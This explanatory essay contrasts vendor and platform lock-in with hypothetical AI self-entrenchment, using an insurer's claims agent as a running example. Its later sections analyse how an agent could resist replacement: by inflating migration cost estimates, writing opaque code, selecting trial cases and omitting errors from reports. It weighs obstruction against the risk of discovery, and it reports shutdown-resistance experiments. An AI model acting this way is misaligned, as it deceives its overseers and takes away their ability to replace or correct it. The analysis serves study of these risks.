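# How AI self-entrenchment would differ from ordinary vendor and platform lock-in

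## What lock-in is and what self-entrenchment would be

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave, because leaving would cost more than the customer would gain. It is common, and economists have studied it for decades in markets such as software, banking and telecommunications. In self-entrenchment, which is hypothetical, an artificial intelligence (AI) system would make itself harder to remove because staying in place serves a goal of its own. The two could look much alike to the customer, since in both cases a replacement that seemed simple turns out to be slow and expensive.

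Suppose an insurer's claims department runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email and databases. The agent reads incoming claims, asks claimants for missing documents, proposes settlements and files notes on each case. The insurer buys the agent's model from vendor V. Vendor W offers the same service for less, and the insurer considers switching.

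### Switching costs, vendor lock-in and platform lock-in

Suppose, with invented figures, that W's offer would save the insurer £400,000 a year over a three-year contract, or £1.2 million in all. Moving would take £300,000 to export and reformat the claim records, £500,000 to connect a new agent to the payment and fraud-checking software, and £700,000 to retrain staff and cover mistakes in the first months. This total of £1.5 million is the switching cost, which is everything a customer loses or must spend to move from one supplier or system to another. It exceeds the savings by £300,000, so the insurer stays with V even though it would choose W if it were starting afresh. V could even raise its price by nearly £100,000 a year before the insurer had a financial reason to leave.

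*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) traces switching costs to any investment specific to the current seller that the customer would have to repeat for a new one. Examples range in size from opening a bank account to learning a software package. Most of the insurer's £1.5 million fits this description. Lock-in is also a matter of degree. The insurer would leave if W raised the saving it offers to £600,000 a year.

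The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, has documented widespread lock-in in cloud computing, where companies rent processing power and storage from providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) reports that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. That figure alone is weak evidence of lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay, but the CMA also identified obstacles to switching: fees for moving data out, features and interfaces that differ between providers, and staff whose skills do not transfer. It found that many customers think the costs of switching, or of using several clouds, outweigh the benefits, and it concluded that the barriers lock customers into their initial choice. The CMA judged that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services, so its findings are evidence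 about lock-in in general, not about AI agents.

Platform lock-in comes instead from the other users, products and data gathered in one place, which no customer can move alone. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish customers who want their own successive purchases to work together from customers who want to be compatible with other users. When users join a network one after another, early choices constrain later ones and create what they call "collective switching costs". Suppose repair garages, hospitals and loss adjusters all send their documents through V's claims portal. The insurer could pay its own £1.5 million to move to W and find that the garages had stayed with V. However, Farrell and Klemperer note that lock-in is seldom absolute.

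### Vendor, developer, model and deployed system

"The insurer cannot get rid of it" is an ambiguous complaint, because "it" might be a company, a trained network or a particular installation.

The vendor is the company that sells access to the model, and the developer is the company that trained it. They may be the same firm. The EU AI Act lists several ways models can reach the market, including software libraries, online interfaces and direct download. W may therefore be selling the same model that the insurer now gets from V.

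In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the existing definitions of "model" and "system" unclear. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, the insurer's deployed system is V's model plus the instructions the claims department wrote, the agent's stored notes, its tools, and its permission to write to the claims database.

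The line matters in practice because a remedy aimed at one layer can miss a problem in another. Sun and colleagues discuss two relevant cases. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added around the model had elicited the output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT as a service, but the personal data at issue may already have become embedded in the model, where changes to the service would not reach it.

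The insurer could likewise change its vendor and keep nearly everything else, if it moves to W and W supplies the same model and imports the agent's notes and instructions. It could also stay with V but lose the old model by accepting an upgrade. Vendor lock-in would keep the insurer with V, while self-entrenchment would keep the deployed system in place, or whichever part of it carried the goal.

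It is an open question which part that would be. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a call to a language model is often stateless, meaning nothing carries over to the next call unless developers build continuity around it. On that view, an agent that pursued a goal for months would depend on its notes and tools as much as on its model.

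### Three conditions for self-entrenchment

A deployed system entrenches itself if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its behaviour raises the cost of removing it.
2. It behaves that way because doing so raises the cost.
3. The goal this serves is its own: an outcome its behaviour is organised to bring about, and that neither its developer nor its user assigned.

The word "because" in the second condition makes a testable claim, that the system would stop the behaviour, or do it less, if the behaviour had no effect on removal. The phrase "its own" only rules out goals that somebody gave the system, and implies nothing about consciousness. A vendor's instruction to retain customers counts as a given goal even when the vendor did not train the model.

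An agent can easily meet the first condition alone. Three years after the insurer installs its agent, a team of forty claims handlers has shrunk to six, nobody has updated the manual for unusual cases, and the managers' dashboards show little besides the agent's scores. The staff have forgotten how to do the work. To remove AI from the department, the insurer would have to hire and train people almost from scratch. Moving to W would be easier, but somebody would still have to check W's agent against correct decisions, and few of the remaining staff could recognise one. The agent caused this by settling claims quickly and well, and it would have behaved the same way if its work had not had this effect.

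*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) offers a simple model of how an organisation gets there. Its cost at time *t* is

C(t) = w_H·H(t) + w_A·A(t) + L(t),

where H is the amount of human review, A is the volume of tasks that pass through AI, the two weights w_H and w_A set what each costs, and L is the cost of delay. Competition pushes the organisation to make C small. Where AI is cheaper and faster, that means cutting human review, on routine claims at first and then on harder ones. Meanwhile the surrounding work adapts to the agent:

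m(t+1) = m(t) + δ·s(t).

Here *m* measures how closely other processes have come to fit the agent, *s* is the share of tasks the agent handles, and δ is the rate of adaptation. The equation has no term for decline, so giving the agent less work slows the growth of *m* but doesn't reverse it. This overstates the permanence of lock-in, since real companies can rehire and retrain. The model is also theoretical, with no data behind it. Still, it reproduces the insurer's predicament without assuming the agent has any aim.

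An agent can also deliberately make itself harder to remove without entrenching itself. Suppose V instructs the agent to stress the dangers of migration whenever a manager asks about exporting data. The agent then discourages migration in order to keep the customer, but the goal is V's. This is vendor lock-in carried out through an AI system. The case is harder to classify if nobody wrote such an instruction but the developer trained the model on a measure of how long customers stay. The tendency to discourage migration would then come from the developer's commercial incentive, even if no one at the company intended it to take that form.

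For a case that meets all three conditions, suppose the agent reads an email about the talks with W and then switches from recording settlement rules in plain English to a shorthand that other software cannot interpret. The shorthand saves no time or money, V neither asked for it nor trained for it, and the agent stops using it when the talks collapse. If the best explanation were that remaining in the insurer's claims department served some outcome nobody had assigned, this would be self-entrenchment. An agent might also try this and fail, for example because W's engineers decode the shorthand in an afternoon. The attempt would still matter for safety, even though it did not change the removal cost.

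*Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws a similar contrast between two reasons regulators may find it hard to terminate an agent. Stopping it may cause large economic losses, or the agent may be able to resist being shut down. The insurer with six claims handlers faces the first problem, and would face it even if its agent did nothing to resist shutdown.

| | Vendor or platform lock-in | Self-entrenchment (hypothetical) |
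|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the means | The vendor, through prices, contracts, formats and interfaces; on a platform, partly the accumulated choices of other users | The deployed system, within the limits of its tools and permissions |
| Who gains | The vendor, in revenue and bargaining power | The system's own goal; the vendor may also gain, without having planned it |
| What ends the dependence | A better rival offer, a cheaper way out (open formats, lower exit fees) or, on a platform, a joint move by many users | Taking away the system's influence over the exit, and retiring whichever part carries the goal |
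| What evidence it leaves | Price lists, contract terms, product designs, internal memos | Action logs, files the system wrote, and behaviour that differs when removal is at stake |

Where the obstacle came from is a better way to tell lock-in from self-entrenchment than who profits, because V keeps its customer either way. An exit fee is in a contract that someone at V drafted, whereas nobody at V wrote the shorthand that appeared in the agent's notes one week in March. The insurer would need the logs to find out why it appeared.

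### How strong the hypothesis is

Nobody has documented a deployed AI system that met all three conditions in a customer's organisation. The evidence for self-entrenchment is indirect, and there are reasons to doubt that current systems are capable of it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues, without measuring it, that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about themselves, and that what looks like persistence in an agent usually comes from the infrastructure around it. A lack of such preferences would not rule out self-entrenchment, because the goal behind it need not be about the system itself. If an agent's behaviour had become organised around keeping its past settlements from being reversed, it would have a reason to obstruct a replacement that might reverse them, even with no preference about its own survival.

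### Dependence that no AI system seeks

People could lose control of AI systems even if no system ever tried to entrench itself. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through ordinary competition. Companies and governments that delegate work to AI outperform those that hold back, so the cautious ones follow or fall behind. Each decision to delegate may be sensible for whoever makes it. But institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and as that need shrinks, so does the pressure to serve them. For example, a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. AI could also give states more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise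 against the change.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind scenarios of this type and objects that they assume, openly or tacitly, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. The insurer example doesn't depend on that assumption, because it requires only that an agent costs less than forty claims handlers and that the board notices the saving.

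A misaligned system, one whose behaviour serves ends its developers and users did not intend, could exploit this pressure. It would not need to sabotage a migration if the insurer was already dismantling its alternatives to the system to save money. If a manager asked whether the agent could also take on the fraud cases, it could truthfully say yes. If the training budget came up for review, it could recommend cutting the refresher course for claims handlers, and a human consultant looking at the same figures might recommend the same. An auditor who later read the board's minutes would find a series of approved savings.

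## How a vendor's commercial strategy creates lock-in

A vendor profits from lock-in because a customer that would find it expensive to leave will pay more to stay. Vendors therefore compete hard for customers who are not yet locked in, often by selling below cost. Economists usually explain this pattern with a two-period model. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) analyses such markets, and Farrell and Klemperer give the model in its simplest form.

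### The two-period model

Suppose vendors V and W each spend 50 to supply one unit of a service. A customer needs one unit in each of two periods and would pay well over 80 for each. Switching vendors between periods would cost the customer 30. Neither vendor can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

If V wins the customer in the first period, W must beat V's price in the second by enough to cover the switching cost. W cannot charge less than 50 without making a loss, so switching would cost the customer at least 80 in total. V can therefore charge just under 80, keep the customer and make a profit of about 30. Both vendors foresee this profit in the first period, so each is willing to lose up to 30 to win the customer. Their bidding pushes the first-period price down to 20.

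With *c* for the unit cost and *s* for the switching cost, the prices are

p₁ = c − s = 20 and p₂ = c + s = 80, so p₁ + p₂ = 2c = 100.

Without a switching cost, the customer would have paid 50 twice, the same total of 100, so in this version lock-in changes when the customer pays but not how much. Farrell and Klemperer therefore warn against reading too much into a single price. The price of 20 is below cost without being predatory, and the price of 80 is far above cost even though the vendors competed fiercely for the customer.

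V's hold on the customer is also limited. If W could supply the service for 40, V could charge no more than 70. If W's cost fell below 20, V could keep the customer only by selling at a loss.

AI vendors offer something like the low first price. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says vendors usually subsidise the use of their AI tools, which makes agents cheap to start and leaves companies to maintain them afterwards. This fits the model but doesn't confirm it, since a vendor might also subsidise use because it expects its own costs to fall.

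The customer breaks even only because the model is so simple. Customers can usually choose how much to buy. At a price of 20 they buy more than they would at cost, and at 80 they buy less, so both periods involve waste. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs and Non-Linear Pricing* (Gabrielsen and Vagstad, 2002) shows that this waste disappears if vendors can use two-part tariffs (a fixed fee plus a price per unit). V could then charge 50 per unit throughout, pay the customer a bonus for signing up and recover it later through a fee. The switching cost would affect only how V and the customer split the gains.

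Competition for new customers may also be too weak to return the vendor's later profit to them through early discounts. Customers who think ahead know that a vendor with a large market share will charge more later, so they respond less to its early discounts. In *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) shows that the first price is still lower than the second, but both can be higher than they would be without switching costs. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, also find higher prices and profits in a market with no end date, where new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. Farrell and Klemperer conclude in their survey of the literature that switching costs can raise or lower average prices but are more likely to raise them.

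### How much lock-in a vendor will pay for

V values the switching cost only for the money it brings in, so V will spend no more on raising it than the increase would bring in. Suppose V has 1,000 customers in their second period and could raise their switching cost from 30 to 40 by storing their records in a private format. V could then charge each of them up to 10 more, or up to 10,000 in total. If the format costs 6,000 to build and maintain, V will build it. If raising the switching cost by another 10 would cost 15,000, V will stop at 40.

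V gains from the customers it already has. For new customers, full competition would push the first price down from 20 to 10, leaving V no better off. So a vendor has the most reason to add obstacles when its existing customers did not expect them, or when competition for new customers is weak.

The same motive can lead a vendor to make leaving easier. Customers may be reluctant to buy from a company that could exploit them later. Farrell and Klemperer describe companies that respond by licensing a second supplier, which customers can switch to at no cost. Vendors may also want to make switching difficult in only one direction. Gillette and its rivals each tried to make blades that would fit the others' razors, and razors that would accept only their own blades.

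A vendor's finances also affect its prices. A vendor has to choose between profiting more from its current customers and building a larger market share for later, and a company short of cash gives less weight to later. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by Chevalier and Scharfstein (1996), which found that the most financially constrained supermarket chains raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. Supermarkets are very different from AI agents, but if the same mechanism applies, the insurer's terms could get worse because V had a bad year, even if the insurer had changed nothing.

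### Obstacles that nobody designed

Many switching costs arise without any strategy by the vendor. Klemperer's 1987 paper distinguishes "artificial" costs, which firms impose through measures such as discounts for repeat purchases, from the costs of learning a new product and of making the change. Frequent-flyer points create an artificial cost. A passenger who changes airline loses them, but no work or equipment goes to waste. Retraining forty claims handlers, by contrast, takes up their time whoever the vendor is.

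AI agents create many switching costs that nobody designed. Companies write long instructions for an agent and refine them to suit how one model behaves. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told IT Brew that another model may interpret the same instructions differently, even if it comes from the same provider. The insurer would have to retest its instructions on W's model, even though nobody at V intended this.

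It is often hard to tell which type a given obstacle belongs to. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, gives the example of Oracle, whose databases support both the standard query language SQL and Oracle's own extension, PL/SQL. The extension let customers run their business logic faster inside the database, but those who wanted to leave had to rewrite decades of accumulated code. Messer, an entrepreneur who urges companies to depend less on the large AI developers, presents this as a trap. Customers did get the speed, though, and they would have faced the same rewriting if Oracle had cared mostly about providing it.

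Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* finds similar features in AI products. Some vendors store agent definitions in a format that only their own software can run, or keep an agent's memory in a form that customers cannot export faithfully. Stacklok sells a competing agent platform and gains if customers worry about these features, but it attributes them to good product design rather than malice. It also accepts that building a model and its surrounding software together helps a developer improve both. Lock-in may begin as a by-product of such a design, but once it brings in revenue, the vendor has a reason not to fix it.

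### Platforms and network effects

Platform lock-in rests on network effects. These are direct when each user benefits from others adopting the product, as with a messaging service. They are indirect when the benefit comes through the other side of a market. For example, more insurers on V's claims portal attract more repair garages, which makes the portal more useful to insurers.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how such a market can settle on one product by accident. Suppose insurers choose between two portals one at a time, in random order. Half of them value V's portal at 10 more than W's, the other half value W's at 10 more than V's, and each insurer already on a portal adds 1 to its value for the next. At first, insurers choose the portal they prefer, and the lead moves back and forth. But once V leads by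 more than 10 insurers, even those who prefer W's portal choose V's, so V's lead can only grow. The winner depends on the order in which insurers choose, and it may not be the portal that would have served them best in the long run.

Nobody plans the lock-in in Arthur's model, because the competing technologies have no owners who set prices. But a company that owns its network has a reason to charge low prices early to gain a lead. Farrell and Klemperer add that customers' expectations can have the same effect as an actual lead, since people join the network they think others will join.

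Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that harmful lock-in of this type is much rarer than economists had supposed. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examines the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly beaten the faster Dvorak layout only because typists learned it first. It found the evidence for Dvorak poor, because a US Navy study that favoured it had serious flaws and a possible conflict of interest, and a later government-commissioned test found no advantage in retraining typists. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) adds that an early choice can have lasting effects without doing harm, and that a choice people later regret may have been sensible given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only when people are stuck with a worse product even though a better, feasible alternative is known. But then somebody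 could make money by moving them, for example by subsidising the first users to switch.

This objection is strong against the claim that lock-in is wasteful, but weaker against the claim that it gives vendors power. Suppose W charges less because its costs are lower, and the insurer's move would save £1.2 million but cost £1.5 million. If the whole £1.5 million pays for necessary work, staying with V is efficient, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. If £400,000 of it is necessary only because V chose a private interface, the unavoidable cost of moving is £1.1 million, and staying wastes £100,000. In both cases V can raise its price somewhat before the insurer leaves. Farrell and Klemperer agree that locked-in buyers alone don't show a competition problem, but they conclude that firms probably choose incompatible products too often.

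### How AI customers fare

Companies that change models usually find it slow. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* on an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those:

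- 70% needed a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% said the change took almost no effort.
- 55% found that the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model.

So about a third of all respondents worked at a company that had recently been through a swap lasting weeks or more. The sample may not be typical. VentureBeat described the samples for its June surveys as self-selected in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, and the June survey closest in subject had 101 respondents. The 70% would not include companies that found a swap too daunting to attempt or companies that were happy with what they had.

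The survey also asked about models rather than vendors, so an upgrade from V would have counted as a swap even if the insurer had stayed. Customers who never leave their vendor therefore still bear some of these costs, as IBM's customers did before the company made its product lines compatible in the 1960s.

The reasons companies gave Marshall mostly concern the fit between a model and the software built for it. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, said that engineers tailor an application to the model they start with, and that a new one may behave differently. Ren Zhang, an AI executive at PayPal, said the company now does less fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples), partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. PayPal thus made it easier to switch models without needing any concession from a vendor.

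Surveys about vendors suggest greater dependence, but the companies behind them have an interest in the result. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71% of the 1,000 senior executives in an IBM study said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model. TechRadar's *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly* covers a survey of 800 executives by Leaseweb, a hosting company. Of these executives, 89% said they could not move critical work off their main cloud provider within three weeks, yet 76% believed they had a high degree of control over moving their data.

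This mismatch may be more informative than the headline figures, because it suggests that customers misjudge their own switching costs. In IBM's study, 91% said they did not fully understand what their AI systems depended on. The security company Snyk examined code instead of asking for opinions. Its scan of 3,044 corporate environments found that an average organisation had about three times as many AI components, including databases, tools and connecting software, as its list of models indicated, according to Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger than your model list* (2026). In the two-period model, the customer knows that its switching cost is 30. A customer that believed it was 10 might reject a price of 75 from V, start moving to W for 50, and end up paying 80.

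There is also evidence that customers are avoiding reliance on a single vendor. Stacklok cites a 2026 survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% a year earlier. A company that already has a contract with W, and staff who know W's models, can bargain better with V. But a company that uses several vendors may still find it hard to replace any one of them. In IBM's study, 73% of respondents called their AI environments intentionally multi-vendor, though 69% attributed the variety to business units making their own decisions. If the insurer uses V for claims and W for marketing, it still has to do most of the work of moving claims away from V.

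AI may lower switching costs more directly, by writing the software that a migration needs. Suppose coding agents halved the insurer's cost of exporting records and connecting a new agent, from £800,000 to £400,000. With £700,000 for retraining and early mistakes, the total would be £1.1 million, and moving to W would now be worth the cost. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) asks a related question, whether companies should use coding agents to build software they used to buy. He finds that the case for building has grown stronger for simple utilities and for custom applications that set a company apart, but much less so for regulated or critical systems.

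Klotz gives two reasons for caution that also apply to migration. By a common rule of thumb, 60–80% of software's lifetime cost comes after initial development, so cheap code saves less than it seems to. Vendors can also use the same tools to tie their products more closely into a customer's work. A company that builds its own software with AI also comes to depend on its AI supplier, and some coding models may favour their maker's services. Klotz's analysis is conceptual and has no data on actual migrations, so it doesn't establish which effect is larger.

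### Rules that make leaving easier

A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Carlsson advises companies to negotiate their exit in the original contract, and Stacklok suggests running a trial export before committing. Regulators have stepped in partly because many customers don't take these steps or are too small to insist on them.

The standard remedies for vendor lock-in are data portability, which lets customers take their data with them; interoperability, which lets products from different vendors work together; and limits on exit fees. The EU's Data Act includes all three. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied since 12 September 2025, and would cover a hosted AI agent that met the Act's definition of a data processing service. A provider may require no more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within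 seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must hand over the customer's data and other digital assets, but not its own trade secrets. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than the switch costs it, and after that date it may not charge for switching.

The interoperability duties depend on the service. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help a customer get comparable results after switching to a new one, while other cloud providers must offer open interfaces. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some switching rules for custom-made services and smaller providers under older contracts.

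Britain has moved more slowly. The CMA's cloud investigation ended in July 2025, when the inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, a legal designation that would let it set rules for each company. The recommendation did not itself require either company to change a fee or an interface.

Industry standards can reduce some lock-in without a regulator. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, appeared in 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it. Stacklok points out that it covers only one layer. A company that switches vendors can now move its tools but still lose its agents' memory and test results.

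Neither the Data Act nor a common standard would do much to reduce the insurer's £700,000 cost of retraining staff and covering early mistakes. The consultancy BCG uses the term "cognitive lock-in" for a company's growing reliance on a model's reasoning instead of its staff's judgement, and notes that contracts are poorly suited to dealing with it.

The remedies work best when the vendor created the obstacle. A regulator can order V to drop a fee or open an interface because V chose to charge the fee and close the interface, and it can fine V for refusing. The remedies also assume that V's hold on the insurer ends once the insurer has left and W has the records. If the obstacle came from the deployed system itself, V could obey every rule and the export might still carry the obstacle to W, along with the agent's notes and instructions.

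## Why and how an AI system might make itself hard to remove

A system that has stopped running can achieve very little, so almost any goal could give an AI system a reason to obstruct its own replacement. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means.

### The argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives an early version of the argument that an AI system might resist being switched off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so an action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own measure. The robot will therefore try to prevent being switched off, even though its designers never built in a fear of death. Omohundro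 calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless designers explicitly counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Applied to removal, it has four steps:

1. The system has a goal and chooses actions that make the goal more likely.
2. For most goals, in most situations, the goal is more likely if the system stays in operation.
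3. The system therefore has a reason to avoid removal.
4. If it can see a way to avoid removal, it will probably take it.

The last step depends on how much the agent could lose by trying. Suppose the insurer's agent aims to protect its past settlements from reversal, and 95% of them will stand if it stays but only 80% if W's agent replaces it. The insurer has a 50% chance of switching, which the agent could cut to 30% by obstructing the move. On average, that would save 3% of the settlements (0.2 × 15%). But if the insurer discovers the obstruction, it will remove the agent and reopen so many cases that only 60% of settlements stand.

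With Δq for the fall in the chance of removal, U for how well the goal does in each case, *d* for the chance of discovery and L for the loss that discovery would bring, obstruction serves the goal only if

Δq × (U_stay − U_removed) > d × L.

Here L is 30.5 percentage points, because undetected obstruction would leave 90.5% of settlements standing on average. Obstruction is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 10%.

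### What the critics dispute

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, staying in place could be very useful to an AI agent even if trying to prevent its removal would not be rational.

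Gallow also tests the claim about "most goals". He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. Between any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. More complex decisions do produce some biases, such as towards keeping its current desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later. If the agent could take one of ten prizes, offered one per day, the first would be its favourite only one time in ten, so it would usually wait. But Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, which is different from a bias towards having more choices later. An agent might prefer Russian roulette to a safe option that ended the game, because surviving a round would give it another choice.

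This result is more informative about all possible minds than about a claims agent. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and nobody sells a system that has them. Developers train agents to carry out long tasks, which usually go better if the agent stays until the end. But his point about the downsides of the attempt fully applies to the insurer's agent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that step 2 covers only one goal at a time, whereas a system may have many. If the system also gives weight to what the insurer's managers want, obstructing them counts against its goals as a whole. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the system's goals are and how much each one matters. Thorstad also objects that the argument doesn't show systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, because a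 catastrophe would frustrate many of their goals too. This second objection hardly applies to the insurer's case, since a stalled migration would frustrate hardly any goals. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene.

Thorstad also examines Elliott Thornley's (2024) theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the future in which nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. He rejects the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A system that respected human preferences could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that something was wrong with its work. However, an agent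 can make itself harder to remove long before anyone asks it to stop. The insurer's agent, for example, might learn of the talks with W from an email that gave it no instruction.

Researchers also disagree about where an unassigned goal would come from. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and they construct unfamiliar situations in which most of those goals would give the system a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models apply what they learn to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino snake. This is a good objection to treating all the goals as equally likely, but training could still sometimes produce a goal slightly different from the intended one. A developer that rewarded an agent for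 settlements that survived appeal might get an agent that tries to stop appeals.

Other critics question the concepts involved. Sharadin (2025) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that step 2 needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts are adequate. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent must preserve its goals. Their objection applies more to whether a system would resist retraining than to whether it would resist replacement.

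### From motive to obstacle

An agent with a motive to stay would also need the means, which depend on what it knows and what the insurer lets it do.

Giving advice requires the fewest permissions, because the agent only has to be allowed to answer questions. Suppose W improves its offer, so that switching would cost £1.5 million and save £1.8 million over three years. The claims director asks the agent what a migration would cost, and it answers £2 million, which is more than the savings. It could defend every item in that estimate, such as a longer overlap between the two systems or a larger reserve for early mistakes. To do this deliberately, the agent must recognise that its answer affects its own removal and know roughly what figure would change the decision. The insurer can protect itself by also asking W, which has an incentive to give a lower estimate.

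The code and records an agent writes have longer-lasting effects. Suppose it has written 300 small scripts that pass data between the claims database and the payment system, and documented them so badly that an engineer needs an extra half-day to understand each one. At £600 a day, this adds £90,000 to the cost of leaving. To do this, the agent needs permission to write code that other systems rely on and must know what a successor would find hard to read, but it doesn't need to know that W exists. Human programmers also document their work badly, so an engineer who found the scripts would have little reason to suspect a motive.

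The agent could distort how managers compare it with its rivals by controlling the information they see. If it writes the weekly report on claims, it can leave out the settlements it got wrong. If W asks for 500 past claims for a trial and the agent selects them, it can choose cases that depend on details found only in its own notes. The agent would need access to the underlying records, and managers would have to rely on it to see them. It would also have to know what managers could learn from other sources, because a single complaint from a claimant could expose an omission.

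Trust makes these methods more effective, since managers who trust the agent check its estimates less and give it wider access. The agent can earn trust through good work, without special knowledge or permissions. But an agent that sought trust in order to stay in place would have to work towards a distant benefit for months, across thousands of separate sessions. That aim would have to persist in the agent's notes or arise again from the model in each session.

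### When entrenchment stops paying

Vendor V stops adding obstacles when the next one would cost more than it brings in. A system that values staying in place isn't limited by revenue in this way. Raising the switching cost from £1.5 million to £2 million protects the system against a better offer from W, and raising the cost to £3 million protects it against an even better one.

The interests of V and the agent can also conflict. V wants to charge as much as it can without losing the insurer, while the agent is more likely to achieve its goal if V charges less. If serving the insurer became unprofitable, V might be glad to lose it, but the agent would still have a reason to obstruct its departure.

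The risk of discovery also limits how many obstacles the agent would create. Suppose the first obstacle lowers the chance of removal from 50% to 30%, and each further obstacle lowers it by half as much as the one before. Three obstacles serve the agent's goal best if each carries a 2% chance of discovery, but only one does if each carries a 5% chance. More frequent audits would therefore reduce the agent's incentive to entrench itself, whatever the insurer was paying. If obstruction carried no risk and did not set back the goal, the agent would have no reason to stop adding obstacles while removal remained possible.

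### The shutdown experiments

The best-known evidence comes from a Palisade Research study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes. The researchers asked thirteen AI models to solve a series of maths problems, and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

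Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

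Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, offer a simpler explanation for the resistance. The user had told the models to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, without saying which mattered more. Working at Google DeepMind, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version. The model went straight to the shutdown in:

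- 7% of episodes with no advance warning;
- 84% when the prompt said a shutdown might come and the model must allow it;
- 100% when the prompt also said that this instruction took precedence over all others;
- 100% when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it;
- 100% under the original instructions when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers.

The model complied in 7% of episodes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to save its results first, so the other 93% weren't necessarily all sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each. Gemini's written reasoning often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle.

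This is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance in this environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on. Even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. They also acknowledge that resistance might return in a modified environment.

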